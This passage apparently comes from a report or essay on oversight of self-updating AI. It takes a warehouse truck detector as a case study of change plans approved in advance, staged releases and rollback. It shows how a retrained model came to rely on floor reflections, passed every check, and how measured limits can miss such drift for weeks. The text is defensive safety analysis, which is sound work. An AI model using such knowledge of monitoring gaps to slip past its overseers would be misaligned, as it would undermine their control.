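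- Permitted changes. The pipeline may retrain the detector's weights once a week. It may not alter the brake, the sensors, the rules for keeping recordings or the acceptance test, and the trucks may not work in new buildings.
- Data checks. Every label carries a full provenance record. Auditors examine 3,000 randomly chosen encounters each week. If they find a person whom the labels missed, the week's recordings stay out of training until engineers know why.
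- Acceptance test. A separate team tests each candidate in warehouses that supply no training data, using dummies in difficult positions. In every listed condition, the candidate must stay within a fixed margin of the first approved version. The team reports only a pass or a fail.
- Staged release. A new version runs on ten trucks for two days, then on 50 for two days, then on all 200. The release stops if the brake has to step in four or more times in the first two days.
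- Rollback. Every truck stores the previous version and the first approved one. The fleet goes back if brake interventions exceed a set rate or a truck fails to stop for somebody.
- Expiry. Permission to update ends after six months, or earlier if the reference data go out of date. The trucks then run slowly on their current version until the assessor renews the plan.

Suppose the brake normally steps in once in 10,000 encounters. Ten trucks have about 10,000 encounters in two days, so a version that is five times worse would cause about five interventions. The rule would stop that version about 73% of the time. It would also stop a harmless version about 2% of the time, or once a year. At the second stage, 50 trucks have about 50,000 encounters, so a harmless version would cause about 5 interventions and the worse one about 25, a difference that would be hard to overlook. Neither stage would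 reveal cases where the radar also misses a person.

### Reflections on the floor

Now suppose the trucks slow down at blind corners until the detector reports that the way is clear. After one retraining, the detector begins to use reflections in the polished concrete to check whether anyone is around the corner. Nobody planned this, but it helps at first because the trucks stop less abruptly and lose less time.

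The plan allows this version because only the weights have changed, the labels are correct, and the test warehouses also have polished floors. The brake activates less often than before, so the staged release raises no concern.

Two months later, the company covers one warehouse floor with matt paint. The reflections disappear, so the detector reports corners as empty when people are walking there. Trucks that used to slow down now arrive at 3 metres per second. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, they need 3.75 metres to stop, so if somebody steps out two metres ahead, the brake can't stop the truck in time. The assessor had accepted the brake assuming that trucks slow down at corners, but nobody had written that assumption into the plan.

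The rollback rule takes effect only after a truck has failed to stop or the brake has activated unusually often. Even then, going back one version may not help, because eight weeks of versions may all rely on reflections. A truck running the first approved version would still slow down, which is a good reason to keep that version on every truck.

A different kind of rule, a speed limit near blind corners, would have prevented the danger. If the fixed software that controls the brake had also held trucks to 1.5 metres per second there, they could have stopped in about 1.3 metres whatever the detector reported. The engineers could have set this limit without foreseeing the reflections, because they only needed to know that people step out from corners.

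### Can limits on behaviour replace a list of changes?

The main objection to approving changes in advance is that a plan can cover only changes somebody could describe beforehand. This is a serious problem for a self-improving agent, whose most useful discoveries may be ones its designers did not expect. The FDA's intensive-care example supports the objection, since the better model needed a new application. The problem with the reflections is worse, because the change fitted the description and was still dangerous.

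Supporters of advance approval can reply that a regulator should limit what the system does, not how it changes. Hazards are easier to list than future changes to a neural network, and more stable. For example, a warehouse will still have blind corners next year, whatever the detector has learned by then. EU machinery law similarly confines a self-evolving machine to its defined task and movement space.

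The reply is convincing where a fixed component can enforce the limit. A speed cap enforced this way, for example, applies to every version of the agent, including versions from a training process that has rewritten itself. A regulator could then approve a wider range of changes than the FDA's plans cover, because a new training method would not by itself weaken the cap.

Approving changes in advance is much less convincing when it relies on limits that someone can only measure. Chakraborty notes that the FDA's guidance does not specify how to measure safety over time, and proposes limits on quantities such as the gap between predicted and true probabilities and the average harm in the worst 5% of cases. In the paper's simulated medical model, monitoring these two quantities would raise an alarm by the sixth month, but the gap began to widen after the fourth, so patients would be at risk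 in between.

The worst-case measure would not solve the trucks' problem either. If each encounter is either a detection or a miss, and misses are as rare as one in a million, nearly all of the worst 5% of encounters are still detections. The miss rate among them is just 20 times the ordinary miss rate, and estimating it takes as much evidence. A new version can break a limit on behaviour such as "miss no more than one person in a million" for weeks before anyone knows.
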